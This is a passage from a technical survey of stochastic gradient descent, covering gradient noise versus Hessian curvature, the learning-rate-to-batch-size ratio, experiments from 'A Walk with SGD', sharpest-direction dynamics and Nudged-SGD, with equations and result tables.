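The assumption that C = H comes from an identity for classifiers. Their usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Differentiating twice gives

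∇²(−log p) = (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ − (∇²p)/p

Averaging over the training set turns the left side into H. The first term on the right becomes the average of g_i g_iᵀ, which is approximately C when the full gradient is close to zero. So C is close to H if the last term averages to zero, which happens when labels occur with exactly the probabilities that the network predicts. Each label's term is then multiplied by p, which cancels the division by p and leaves the sum of ∇²p over all labels. This sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the network's weights are.

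In a model of a biased coin, for example, the variance of the gradient equals the second derivative of the loss at the best fit. The model has one weight w and gives heads the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If 30 per cent of the tosses are heads, the best p is 0.3. The gradient is then −0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The second derivative is p(1 − p), which is also 0.21.

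Image datasets are different, because each training image has one fixed label. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the predicted probabilities can then match the data only if the network gives every correct label a probability of 1, which requires infinitely large weights. They also note that doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C, so the two can be equal at only one scale of the loss.

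The two assumptions behind the formula also conflict with each other. If the average loss is zero at the minimum and no example can have a negative loss, every example's loss is at its minimum, so every g_i is zero and so is C. With squared error, the Hessian H is usually not zero at such a point, so C and H differ. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) shows that for a linear model with squared error, C lies between (2E + σ²)·H and (4E + σ²)·H, where E is the loss above its minimum and σ² is the noise in the labels. Without label noise, the gradient noise shrinks as the loss falls, and the weights don't keep fluctuating at the loss that the formula gives.

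C and H are still related, but more loosely. Zhang and colleagues expressed C for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the coordinates of the Hessian's eigenvectors. The average correlation between the noise in two different directions was 0.066, against about 0.2 when they rotated C at random, so C and H nearly share their eigenvectors. Within a single fully connected layer, the noise variance along an eigenvector grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent of about 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At 1.4, a direction with ten times the curvature has 25 times the noise variance. Their explanation is that C depends on the average of the squared curvatures of individual examples, while H is a plain average, so examples with very sharp losses count for more in C. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward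 Flat Minima*, report a near-perfect match between C and the Fisher matrix, which is the first term of the identity averaged over the network's own predicted labels. They compared only the diagonals, on small networks, so this is weak evidence about C and H.

The formula for the expected loss doesn't require C = H. Whatever the variance of the noise along each eigenvector, the same calculation gives a loss of (η/4S)·Tr(C) above the minimum. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, compared Tr(H) with Tr(C) for a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 at nine combinations of η and S. Runs with the same η/S had closely matching accuracy curves. But Tr(H) was 2.4 to 11.8 times Tr(C), and at a batch size of 100, Tr(H) rose from 22 million to 46 million as η went from 0.08 to 0.5, whereas Jastrzębski and colleagues would expect it to fall.

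These traces are hard to trust. In the first run Tr(C) is 9.5 million, η is 0.08 and S is 100, so the formula gives an expected loss of about 1,900, far above the loss of any working classifier. Luo and Wang also reported that the traces matched under log loss but differed under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, although those two losses are the same function for images with a single correct label. They are right to object to assuming C = H, but the size of the difference between C and H remains uncertain.

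### Experiments with the ratio

Jastrzębski and colleagues first checked whether equal ratios give equal training curves. They trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.001 and S = 128, and again with η = 0.005 and S = 640. The curves were very similar, and they also matched when one run cycled the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005 and the other cycled the batch size between 128 and 640. In further runs with batch sizes above 50, scaling η linearly with batch size reproduced the training curve for a batch size of 50 more closely than scaling η with the square root of batch size did.

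They then measured the width of minima in four-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept only the networks that reached about 100 per cent training accuracy in 300 epochs. The Hessian's trace required too much computation, so they measured λ_max and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries). Both fell as η/S rose, and validation accuracy improved. Different learning rates and batch sizes with the same ratio gave similar accuracy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was far flatter and more accurate at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.001, at both batch sizes tested.

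Another experiment compared schedules for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The researchers tuned the learning rate and cycle length for each schedule and measured sharpness where validation accuracy was best.

| Schedule | λ_max | Training loss | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 19.46 | 0.056 | 88.17 |
| Learning rate cycles in steps | 10.96 | 0.054 | 90.23 |
| Batch size cycles in steps | 9.04 | 0.057 | 90.24 |
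| Learning rate rises and falls in a triangle | 9.79 | 0.067 | 89.94 |

The first three rows have almost the same loss, but the two cyclic schedules among them have about half the sharpness of the constant one. This agrees with the trade-off in the formula if the cycles expose the network to more noise. Cycling the batch size works as well as cycling the learning rate, which is good evidence that the noise level is what matters in these runs. The evidence that flatness itself improves accuracy is weaker, as it was in the comparisons of batch sizes.

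The memorisation test used MNIST with random labels on 25 or 50 per cent of the training images. A small network trained for 1,000 epochs can memorise the random labels, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. Among networks that had memorised at least 99.9 per cent of the random labels, those trained with a higher η/S had better validation accuracy. The correlation between the ratio and the norm of the Hessian was −0.58. Since all these networks had memorised the random labels, the noise must have helped in some way other than preventing memorisation.

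The researchers also tested how far the learning rate and batch size could grow at a fixed ratio before training behaved differently. They started from η = 0.1 and S = 50 and multiplied both by the same factor. Training curves and final accuracy stayed similar up to a certain factor, beyond which they differed and some runs diverged. With a smaller training set, this happened at a smaller factor. The researchers had expected the failure because a large η makes the numerical solution inaccurate, and because the Gaussian approximation breaks down when the batch is large and the dataset small.

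### Good generalisation without the noise

If the noise in SGD leads to minima that generalise well, removing it should make generalisation worse. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). The table shows their changes, each added to the ones before it.

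| Training | Epochs | Validation accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, batch 128 | 300 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same recipe | 300 | 75.42 |
| + longer training and slower warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| + cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| + gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| + penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

More steps and the cap recovered most of the lost accuracy, and neither involves noise. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient did little or made the results worse. To remove the randomness of flipping and cropping images during training, Geiping and colleagues also fixed ten altered copies of each image in advance. The fully deterministic run reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, against 95.20 for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

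The gradient penalty deserves a closer look, because it brings the ratio back. It adds to the loss η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient over fixed blocks of images. For blocks of S images, that average is roughly |g|² + Tr(C)/S, so the penalty is about

(η/4)·|g|² + (η/4S)·Tr(C)

The second term is the same expression as the expected loss above the minimum in SGD. So although the full-batch run has no random noise, its objective still penalises the gradient covariance, with a weight proportional to η/S. The experiment shows that random sampling isn't necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10, and is compatible with the view that η/S controls how strongly ordinary SGD favours some solutions over others.

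### Learning rates at which the equation fails

Testing the differential equation with an ordinary numerical solution takes a lot of computation, because it needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at many tiny time steps. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a method that takes less. They cut the learning rate by a factor l and increase the noise in each step to compensate. Each step uses two independent mini-batches and combines their gradients with the weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. For l = 5 these are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but the variance is 2² + 1² = 5 times as large. Five steps of size η/5 then add as much noise as one ordinary step of size η. The procedure converges to the equation as l grows, so if a run doesn't change with l, the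 equation describes it well.

They applied this to a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With η = 0.8 and S = 128, validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every l up to 32. With η = 6.4 and S = 1,024, the same ratio, the curves for larger l settled on a different path from SGD's. Here SGD did worse than the equation, so the size of the steps can explain the loss of accuracy at large batch sizes, but the noise level can't.

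For networks with normalisation layers, Li and colleagues also prove a limit on linear scaling that depends on the total variance of the mini-batch gradient, N, and the squared length of the full gradient, G. With the tolerance they chose, linear scaling should fail when η and S are multiplied by more than about 2(1 + N/G). If N is seven times G in a small-batch run, the limit is a factor of 16. In their experiments, test error began to rise close to the predicted limit. They stress that linear scaling can sometimes work even where the equation fails.

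The Gaussian approximation seems harmless. Li and colleagues replaced mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance and got 89.3 per cent test accuracy, against 89.4 for SGD and 75.5 for full-batch gradient descent with the same learning rate schedule. The covariance of the noise therefore matters, but the exact shape of its distribution hardly does. The rule based on the ratio of learning rate to batch size is specific to SGD. For adaptive methods such as Adam, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a different equation, which implies that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

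Recent work still uses the equation. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) justifies it as a simplified description that has tracked optimisers closely on many architectures, but acknowledges that it can break down at large η. In a quadratic model, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared the equation with the exact average over SGD steps and with simulated runs, and all three gave almost the same final loss.

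The quadratic case also shows what goes wrong. In discrete steps, with the noise variance along an eigenvector held at λ/S, the average of z² after one step is (1 − ηλ)²·E(z²) + η²λ/S. It settles at

E(z²) = η / (S·(2 − ηλ))

whereas the differential equation gives η/(2S). For η = 0.1 and λ = 2, the true value is 11 per cent higher. At λ = 10 it is twice as high, at λ = 19 it is 20 times as high, and at λ = 20, which is 2/η, it is infinite. The differential equation has no such limit. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L₀,L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) makes the same point for the noiseless version, which converges on a quadratic at any learning rate. A run with η = 0.1 and S = 50 and one with η = 1 and S = 500 obey the same differential equation, but on a quadratic the first is stable up to a curvature of 20 and the second only up to 2.

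## A Walk with SGD, 2018

The differential equation describes SGD well only when the steps are small, and people often train networks with larger ones. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) instead measured the loss surface along the path SGD takes at ordinary learning rates. They concluded that SGD spends most of training jumping between the walls of a valley, above its floor. In their account, the learning rate η controls the height above the floor, and the batch size S controls how far SGD explores.

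### The loss between two iterates

A training log usually has one loss value per step. If the loss goes from 1.50 to 1.48, the weights may have slid down a gentle slope, or they may have jumped across a dip and landed slightly lower on the far side. To tell these apart, Xing and colleagues examined the straight line between the weights before an update, w, and after it, w′. For each step they computed:

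- the loss at ten evenly spaced points (1 − α)·w + α·w′, with α between 0 and 1. SGD chooses the step from a mini-batch, but these losses use the whole training set;
- the valley floor, which is the lowest loss on the line, and the height, which is the average loss of the two ends minus the floor;
- the cosine of the angle between this step's gradient and the previous one. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite;
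- the distance of the weights from their initial values.

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, had already plotted the loss along the line from the initial to the final weights and found a smooth descent with no barriers. But training may never visit the regions that line crosses, whereas lines between consecutive iterates stay close to the actual path.

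The main runs trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with learning rate η = 0.1, batch size S = 100 and no momentum. The team repeated them with a ResNet-56, with a fully connected network on MNIST, and with VGG-11 on part of Tiny ImageNet, and reported the same pattern each time.

### Dips, barriers and heights

With full-batch gradient descent, the lines began to show a dip after about 15 steps. The cosine turned negative at the same time and was close to −1 after about 20 steps, so each gradient pointed almost exactly opposite to the one before. The valley floor fell smoothly throughout. After 40 steps the weights were a distance of about 1.4 from where they started.

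With SGD, the loss also dipped between iterates on most steps. Its cosines were much less negative, and after 40 steps it had travelled about 1.7. The valley floor rose and fell from step to step, which Xing and colleagues took as a sign of rough terrain.

"A Walk with SGD" compares SGD's motion to gradient descent on a quadratic with one sharp and one flat axis, which can overshoot along the sharp axis while moving steadily along the flat one.

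They then looked for barriers, meaning steps on which some point on the line has a higher loss than both ends. In epochs of 450 steps each, VGG-11 crossed no barriers in epochs 1 and 10, 5 in epoch 25 and 13 in epoch 100. ResNet-56 crossed 0, 0, 2 and 23 in the same epochs. The MNIST network crossed none in epoch 1, 3 in epoch 10 and 5 in epoch 25. They measured barrier heights only for VGG-11, where the barriers in late epochs were tiny compared with the loss. These results were surprising at the time because Keskar and colleagues and Hoffer and colleagues had pictured the noise as pushing SGD over barriers and out of sharp minima.

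Halving the learning rate lowered the average height in every epoch they measured:

| Epoch | VGG-11, η = 0.1 | VGG-11, η = 0.05 | ResNet-56, η = 0.3 | ResNet-56, η = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0102 | 0.0380 | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 0.0199 | 0.0050 | 0.0131 | 0.0034 |
| 25 | 0.0104 | 0.0035 | 0.0094 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |

Larger batches made the cosine more negative and kept the weights closer to their starting point, whereas changing η barely moved the cosine. *A Walk with SGD* therefore proposes that a large η carries SGD over the bumps on the valley floor, while the randomness from a small S moves it along the valley, so that it reaches flatter regions sooner. If that is right, SGD with a large batch and a proportionally large learning rate can't fully reproduce the behavior of SGD with a small batch, contrary to the theory in which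 only η/S matters.

As evidence that SGD does reach flatter regions, "A Walk with SGD" tracks the largest Hessian eigenvalue of VGG-11 during training. It fell for most of training and rose towards the end, when validation accuracy dipped. The paper describes this correlation as mild, and it comes from a few runs. The eigenvalue was much larger with batch normalisation in evaluation mode than in training mode, and the paper reports the training-mode value because that is what SGD encounters.

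Since the height shrinks as training goes on, raising the learning rate η for a while might help keep SGD above the bumps. "A Walk with SGD" compares a schedule that raises the rate, holds it and then lowers it with one that cycles up and down repeatedly, and finds the repeated cycles unnecessary. Both schedules did only slightly better than the usual stepwise decay.

### What a dip between two iterates implies

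The measurements are careful, but the step from "there is a dip on the line" to "SGD is bouncing between steep walls" needs checking. On a locally quadratic loss this takes a few lines. Let g be the full gradient at w and g_B the mini-batch gradient, so the full step is −η·g_B. After a fraction α of the step, the loss is

L(w − αη·g_B) = L(w) − αη·(g·g_B) + ½α²η²·g_BᵀHg_B

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the position of the lowest point:

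α* = (g·g_B) / (η·g_BᵀHg_B)

If α* is between 0 and 1, the lowest point lies between the iterates and the step overshoots it. At α* = 1, the step lands exactly on the lowest point.

In full-batch descent, g_B = g. With η = 0.1 and a gradient along a direction of curvature λ = 15, the lowest point along the step is at α* = 1/(ηλ) = 1/1.5 = 0.67. The weights pass it two thirds of the way along and stop on the far wall, where the gradient is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 times the old one, so the cosine is −1. Without noise, the loss can dip along a step only if the curvature along the gradient exceeds 1/η, which is half the stability threshold. A dip in full-batch descent therefore does show that the walls are steep for the step size.

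Now take SGD with the same η in a flat region. The curvature is 2 in every direction, a tenth of the threshold of 20. The squared length of g is 1, and the noise in g_B has a total variance of 9. Without noise, α* would be 1/(0.1 × 2) = 5, so the bottom would be five steps ahead. With noise, the average of g·g_B is still 1, but the average of g_BᵀHg_B is 2 × (1 + 9) = 20. Using these averages,

α* = 1 / (0.1 × 20) = 0.5

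The loss is lowest exactly halfway along the step, even though the region is very flat. Most of the step is noise, which mostly moves the weights sideways. The small downhill part of the step lowers the loss at first, and then the upward curvature in all the other directions raises it again. Noise alone can therefore produce the same dip as bouncing between steep walls.

The answer is one half because the two ends of the line are equally high on average, and the lowest point of a parabola lies midway between two points of equal height. The average change in loss over one step is −η|g|² + ½η²·g_BᵀHg_B, which here is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. In this flat region, SGD would settle at an average squared gradient of 1, where the noise and the slope balance. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, prove a general version: whenever SGD has settled into an oscillation, the average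 of g_BᵀHg_B is about 2/η times |g|², whatever the curvature. Their simplest example has a single weight and two training points, at 1 and −1, with a curvature of 1. With η = 0.1, the weight keeps moving around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, although the curvature is only one twentieth of the stability limit, 2/η.

Mutschler and Zell (2021), in *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective*, repeated the measurement in much finer detail. They trained a ResNet-20 on 8 per cent of CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, and computed the full training loss at 167 points along each step's direction, which took 1.67 million passes through the data. The curves were almost exact parabolas, which supports using a quadratic here. SGD overshot the lowest point at essentially every step, but a learning rate of 0.05 from the same points would have landed very close to it. That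 puts α* at about 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

They read this as showing that 0.05 is the locally optimal rate, and that SGD with that rate performs nearly exact line searches. The argument from level loss suggests instead that a run at 0.05 would also overshoot by about half a step once its loss stopped falling quickly. Such a run did worse overall than the one at 0.1. They also looked for the kind of valley boundaries that Xing and colleagues describe and found none.

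The same doubt applies to the rough floor. Even in a smooth bowl, noise carries SGD uphill on some steps and downhill on others, and the lowest loss on each line rises and falls with it. An uneven floor is therefore not evidence of bumps in the surface. The barrier test is stricter because an upward-curving parabola has no hump, and almost no barriers appeared in the first ten epochs.

### Does the learning rate set the height?

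The heights can be checked in the same way. When the dip is in the middle of the line, each end lies η²/8 · g_BᵀHg_B above it, which is 0.025 in the flat example. If the curvature and gradients stayed the same, halving η would cut the height to a quarter. For VGG-11, the measured heights fell by factors of 6.1, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.3 in epochs 1, 10, 25 and 100. Much of the learning rate's effect on height therefore comes from shorter steps staying closer to the middle of the line.

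But the formula also contains the gradient noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size S. Where noise dominates, halving the batch size roughly doubles the height. Xing and colleagues tabulate heights only for different learning rates, so they don't show that the height is independent of batch size, and on a quadratic it does depend on it. Exploration also depends on the learning rate as well as the batch size. They write that both small batches and large learning rates help SGD travel further.

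The cosine is harder to explain away. In the flat example, the full gradient after the step is g − ηHg_B, and its dot product with g_B averages 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1. Dividing by the average squared length of g_B, which is 10, gives a cosine of about −0.1. In general, when the loss is level, the cosine is roughly minus the average curvature along the steps divided by the threshold 2/η. In a valley of fixed curvature, doubling η would double the cosine, and changing S would barely change it.

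Xing and colleagues found instead that changing η made no significant difference to the cosine, and that larger batches made it more negative. If the quadratic approximation holds, the curvature along SGD's steps must have fallen as η rose and risen as S rose. This is better evidence than the dips that the learning rate and batch size affect where SGD goes, but it depends on that approximation and on the loss falling slowly. Andreyev and Beneventano separate noise from curvature more directly by changing η or S in the middle of a run.

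*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) also supports the idea that SGD travels along the valley while staying confined across it. It tracked SGD along individual eigenvectors of the Hessian in an image classifier and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The spread of the weights kept growing along nearly flat directions, but along sharp ones it soon levelled off at a value that depends on the curvature and the mini-batch noise. This pattern doesn't require the walls to be near the stability limit or the floor to have bumps.

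### Noise of the same size in every direction

If small batches help by adding randomness, adding noise to full-batch descent might help too. Xing and colleagues tested this using Gaussian noise with the same variance for every weight. They set the variance to 0.05 or 0.1 times the largest gradient variance in the network at the start of training, and trained until the loss stopped falling.

Both noisy runs got stuck at a higher training loss than plain full-batch gradient descent and had worse validation accuracy. They also moved much further from the starting point, further than SGD did over the same number of updates. The final weights had a norm of 369 with the weaker noise and 443 with the stronger, compared with 87 for plain gradient descent and 82 for SGD. Switching to SGD freed the stuck runs, but lowering the learning rate or turning off the noise did not.

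This result is useful evidence against the idea that exploration is good in itself, since the runs that wandered furthest did worst. It is weaker evidence about the shape of SGD's noise. Every weight received an amount of noise set by the largest variance in the network, so the total may have been far greater than in SGD. A fair test of shape would keep the total fixed.

Xing and colleagues attribute the failure to the relation between the gradient covariance and the Hessian. They argue that this relation concentrates SGD's noise in sharp directions, where the noise keeps the weights from settling until they reach a wider region. Andreyev and Beneventano also found that the structure of the noise matters. In their experiments, SGD with batches of 16 held sharpness well below 2/η, but equal noise in every direction did not.

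### Above the barriers or between valleys

"A Walk with SGD" also argues that a large learning rate lets SGD pass over barriers that would stop it lower down. If so, SGD with a small learning rate should run into the barriers on the valley floor and have to cross them, but Xing and colleagues found that it didn't. They suggest that it can keep descending in other directions. This is plausible, but then the barriers no longer explain very well why small learning rates lead to worse generalisation.

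Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do find barriers, by comparing whole runs instead of single steps. They trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images many times from the same starting weights. All the runs they compare reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but they ended in several separate clusters. They measured the similarity of two solutions by taking the test images that at least one network misclassifies and computing the share that both misclassify. The loss along the line between two solutions had almost no barrier when their similarity was 0.95, but a large one when it was 0.625.

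*A Walk with SGD* tests when SGD commits to a valley by training with η = 0.05 and S = 50, copying the weights at various times, and continuing from each copy with full-batch descent at the same learning rate. Keskar and colleagues had similarly switched from small to large batches, but here the second phase has no randomness. The assumption is that full-batch training descends into whichever valley the weights are in when copied.

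Copies from very early in training, such as step 20, ended in sharp solutions with a high test loss, while those from later steps ended in progressively flatter solutions with a lower test loss. Flatness here means the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, and it accounted for about three quarters of the variation in final test loss (R² = 0.76). The solutions stopped changing around when the training loss first fell below 0.1, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time. They also varied η from 0.001 to 0.1 and S from 10 to 1,000, with 20 runs for each combination. Smaller batches and larger learning rates delayed freezing, even after correcting for the length of the steps, and led to flatter solutions.

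They explain this with a two-dimensional model. One coordinate measures progress in training, and the other crosses a ridge between a sharp valley and a flat one of equal depth. The ridge starts low and grows as training proceeds. The noise is stronger where the curvature is larger, so it throws the weights out of the sharp valley more often than out of the flat one. At any fixed point in training, more noise weakens the preference for the flat valley because it makes hopping easier in both directions. But it also keeps the weights hopping until later in training, when the valleys differ more in how strongly they hold the weights, and this second effect is larger. In their approximate formula, if one valley is twice as flat as the other, four times the noise halves the odds of ending in the sharp one.

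This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 results, because the two teams measured different lines. Weights can reach the other side of a ridge without crossing a barrier on any single step, either by going around the end of the ridge or by crossing before it has risen. The timing fits this explanation, since Xing and colleagues counted no barriers in the first epoch for any of the three networks, which is when Yang and colleagues would expect the most hopping. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the networks and datasets differ.

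The 2026 results fit less well with separate roles for η and S. The two-valley model depends on the product of the learning rate and the noise from small batches, much as in the theory based on η/S. In the network experiments, both had the same kind of effect.

The continuation experiment shows convincingly that SGD's early path leads to a flatter region than full-batch descent reaches from the same early points. It is less clear whether SGD moves between valleys. Full-batch descent with η = 0.05 has its own stability threshold, a sharpness of 40, and may leave a sharp region by itself, so it may not end in the valley where it started. The overlap in test errors is also only an indirect sign of separate valleys, and it explained 64 per cent of the variation in barrier height across many pairs of solutions.

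Yang and colleagues also argue that their mechanism needs no instability, since in the model SGD prefers the flat valley even when both valleys are stable. Whether this also holds for the network is still open, because an average over ten eigenvalues doesn't determine whether the largest stayed below 40.

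## The sharpest directions and the length of the SGD step, 2018–2019

Xing and colleagues inferred steep valley walls from dips in the loss between iterates, but noise alone can produce the same dips. Measuring the curvature directly avoids this problem. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss...* (2018), Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues computed the largest Hessian eigenvalues and their eigenvectors throughout training, and compared the length of SGD's steps along these sharpest directions with the curvature there.

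Most of the experiments trained two networks without batch normalisation, ResNet-32 and SimpleCNN, on CIFAR-10. SimpleCNN has four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 590,000 weights. The team estimated the eigenvalues with the Lanczos method on about 5 per cent of the data.

### Curvature rises and then peaks

The top eigenvalues rose at the start of training and then peaked. With a larger learning rate η or a smaller batch size S, the peak was lower and came earlier. So SGD first moves into sharper regions rather than drifting steadily towards flatter ones. Xing and colleagues had found that sharpness fell for most of training, which is consistent with this if their run, at η = 0.1, passed its peak almost immediately.

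In one run plotted by Jastrzębski and colleagues, η is 0.005 and λ_max peaks near 160. At the peak, ηλ_max is 0.8, so without noise each step would multiply the distance to the minimum along the sharpest direction by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The full-batch limit 2/η is 400, so the peak is only 40 per cent of it. Mini-batch noise lowers the limit, as later work on SGD's stability explains.

VGG-11 and a ResNet-32 with batch normalisation behaved in much the same way, and large momentum lowered the peak curvature, as a larger η does. In a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the curvature also had a ceiling that depended on η and S, but it took many epochs to rise.

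Changing η during a run is a more direct test. The researchers trained at η = 0.1 for 10, 20, 40 or 80 epochs and then continued at 0.01, which raises the full-batch threshold from 20 to 200. After a short first stage, curvature grew once the learning rate dropped, as expected if the large steps had been holding it down. The final validation accuracy was also lower. After a longer first stage the curvature could also decay, so a higher limit permits sharpening but doesn't guarantee it.

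### Steps along the sharpest direction

Jastrzębski and colleagues next tested how SGD's steps change the loss along the sharpest direction. They trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, projected the mini-batch gradient onto the top eigenvector, and moved the weights along that direction only, by α times the usual step. Doubling the step (α = 2) raised the loss by 2.1 per cent on average for SimpleCNN and by 3 per cent for ResNet-32. For ResNet-32, α = 4 raised it by 13.1 per cent, while α = 0.25 and α = 0.5 lowered it by about 0.5 per cent. They concluded that steps of the usual length don't reduce the loss along this direction.

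Noisy gradient descent on a parabola gives roughly this pattern. Suppose noise has moved the weights around along one direction until the average loss there has stopped changing. An ordinary step then leaves the average loss unchanged, and a step α times as long changes it in proportion to α² − α. For α = 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4, α² − α is −0.19, −0.25, 2 and 12, compared with measured changes of −0.5, −0.5, 3 and 13.1.

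Sharp directions settle into this state quickly. At ηλ = 0.8, less than 1 per cent of the initial distance is left after three steps, and the rest of the displacement comes from recent noise. But directions settle into this state at any curvature below the limit, so the experiment can't show whether SGD is close to instability. The better evidence for a step-size limit is that the peak moves with η and S.

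SGD's steps also align with the sharpest directions far more than they would by chance. The average cosine between the mini-batch gradient and the five sharpest directions peaked between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on η and the network. For a random vector in SimpleCNN's weight space, it would be about 0.001. If all five cosines were 0.3, the five directions would account for 5 × 0.3² = 45 per cent of the gradient's squared length.

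To find out what this large component does, the researchers took SimpleCNN after four epochs of SGD and continued training with three variants of it:

- *SGD top* keeps only the part of each mini-batch gradient along the current top eigenvector.
- *SGD constant top* keeps only the part along the top eigenvector at the moment of the switch, which stays fixed afterwards.
- *SGD no top* removes the part along the current top eigenvector and keeps everything else.

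SGD top moved to a region with a lower λ_max, but its loss went up. SGD no top moved to a sharper region, and its loss was about as low as that of ordinary SGD. Movement along the sharpest direction therefore did little to reduce the loss but kept the curvature down. The variants differed only in which part of the gradient they used, so this comparison is better evidence about causes than a correlation across batch sizes.

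### Nudged-SGD

If steps along the sharpest directions are mostly wasted, shortening them might help. Nudged-SGD splits the mini-batch gradient into g_top, its part along the K sharpest directions, and g_rest, and gives the two parts different learning rates:

w ← w − γη · g_top − η · g_rest

With γ = 1, Nudged-SGD is ordinary SGD, and with γ = 0.01 its steps along the K sharpest directions are a hundred times shorter. Jastrzębski and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 20 and recomputed the eigenvectors at the start of each epoch, which made each epoch take two to three times as long. They say they weren't trying to build a practical optimiser. The table shows their results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with a base learning rate of 0.01 in the Nudged-SGD rows. The Hessian norm is the Frobenius norm at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, approximated from the top 50 eigenvectors.

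| Method | Hessian norm | Test accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy at epoch 50 (%) | Final training loss | Distance from start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudged-SGD, γ = 0.01 | 1,018 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 0.013 | 21.1 |
| Nudged-SGD, γ = 0.1 | 931 | 87.2 | 69.0 | 0.009 | 21.3 |
| SGD, η = 0.01 (γ = 1) | 272 | 86.6 | 63.0 | 0.017 | 22.9 |
| Nudged-SGD, γ = 5 | 111 | 85.5 | 52.3 | 1.172 | 25.3 |
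| SGD, η = 0.005 | 678 | 86.0 | 49.9 | 0.062 | 18.9 |
| SGD, η = 0.1 | 24 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 0.001 | 50.7 |

With K = 20 and γ = 0.01, Nudged-SGD reached a λ_max of about 8,000, more than fifty times the value of about 150 for SGD at the same η. The full-batch threshold for η = 0.01 is 200, but Nudged-SGD uses a learning rate of 0.0001 along the 20 sharpest directions, which raises the threshold there to 20,000. Ordinary SGD could not have stayed where λ_max is 8,000, because every step would have multiplied a displacement along the sharpest direction by 1 − 80 = −79. This result strongly supports the claim that step length limits sharpness.

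Nudged-SGD also differs from Newton's method in that it shortens steps by a fixed factor γ. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so it shortens each step in proportion to the curvature. On a quadratic with five eigenvalues of 100 and the rest equal to 1, Nudged-SGD with K = 5, γ = 0.01 and a base rate of 1 takes exactly Newton's steps. But a neural network's curvature changes during training, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found that with the same K and γ, training moved into regions so sharp that even the shortened steps were too long.

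Low curvature was not necessary for good test accuracy. With K = 20, Nudged-SGD reached 88 per cent at a Hessian norm of 1,100. Ordinary SGD with η = 0.1 reached 88.0 per cent at a norm of 24, about 46 times smaller. On SimpleCNN, Nudged-SGD with γ = 0.1 and ordinary SGD with η = 0.05 both reached 87.4 per cent, at norms of 294 and 34 respectively.

In the table, the relation between sharpness and accuracy depends on which hyperparameter is varied. Among the three SGD runs, which differ only in learning rate, flatter solutions are more accurate. Among the runs with a base rate of 0.01, which differ only in γ, sharper solutions are more accurate. The run with γ = 5 never fitted the training data, so it is weak evidence about minima, but the other three runs show the same trend.

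Dinh and colleagues had already constructed, by rescaling the weights by hand, sharp minima that generalise well, whereas Nudged-SGD reaches its sharp minima by training. The run with η = 0.1 ended more than twice as far from its starting point as the one with γ = 0.01, so if its weights are also larger, part of the difference in the Hessian norm may be due to scale. Scale could hardly explain why accuracy rises with sharpness at a fixed η, where all the runs travelled similar distances.

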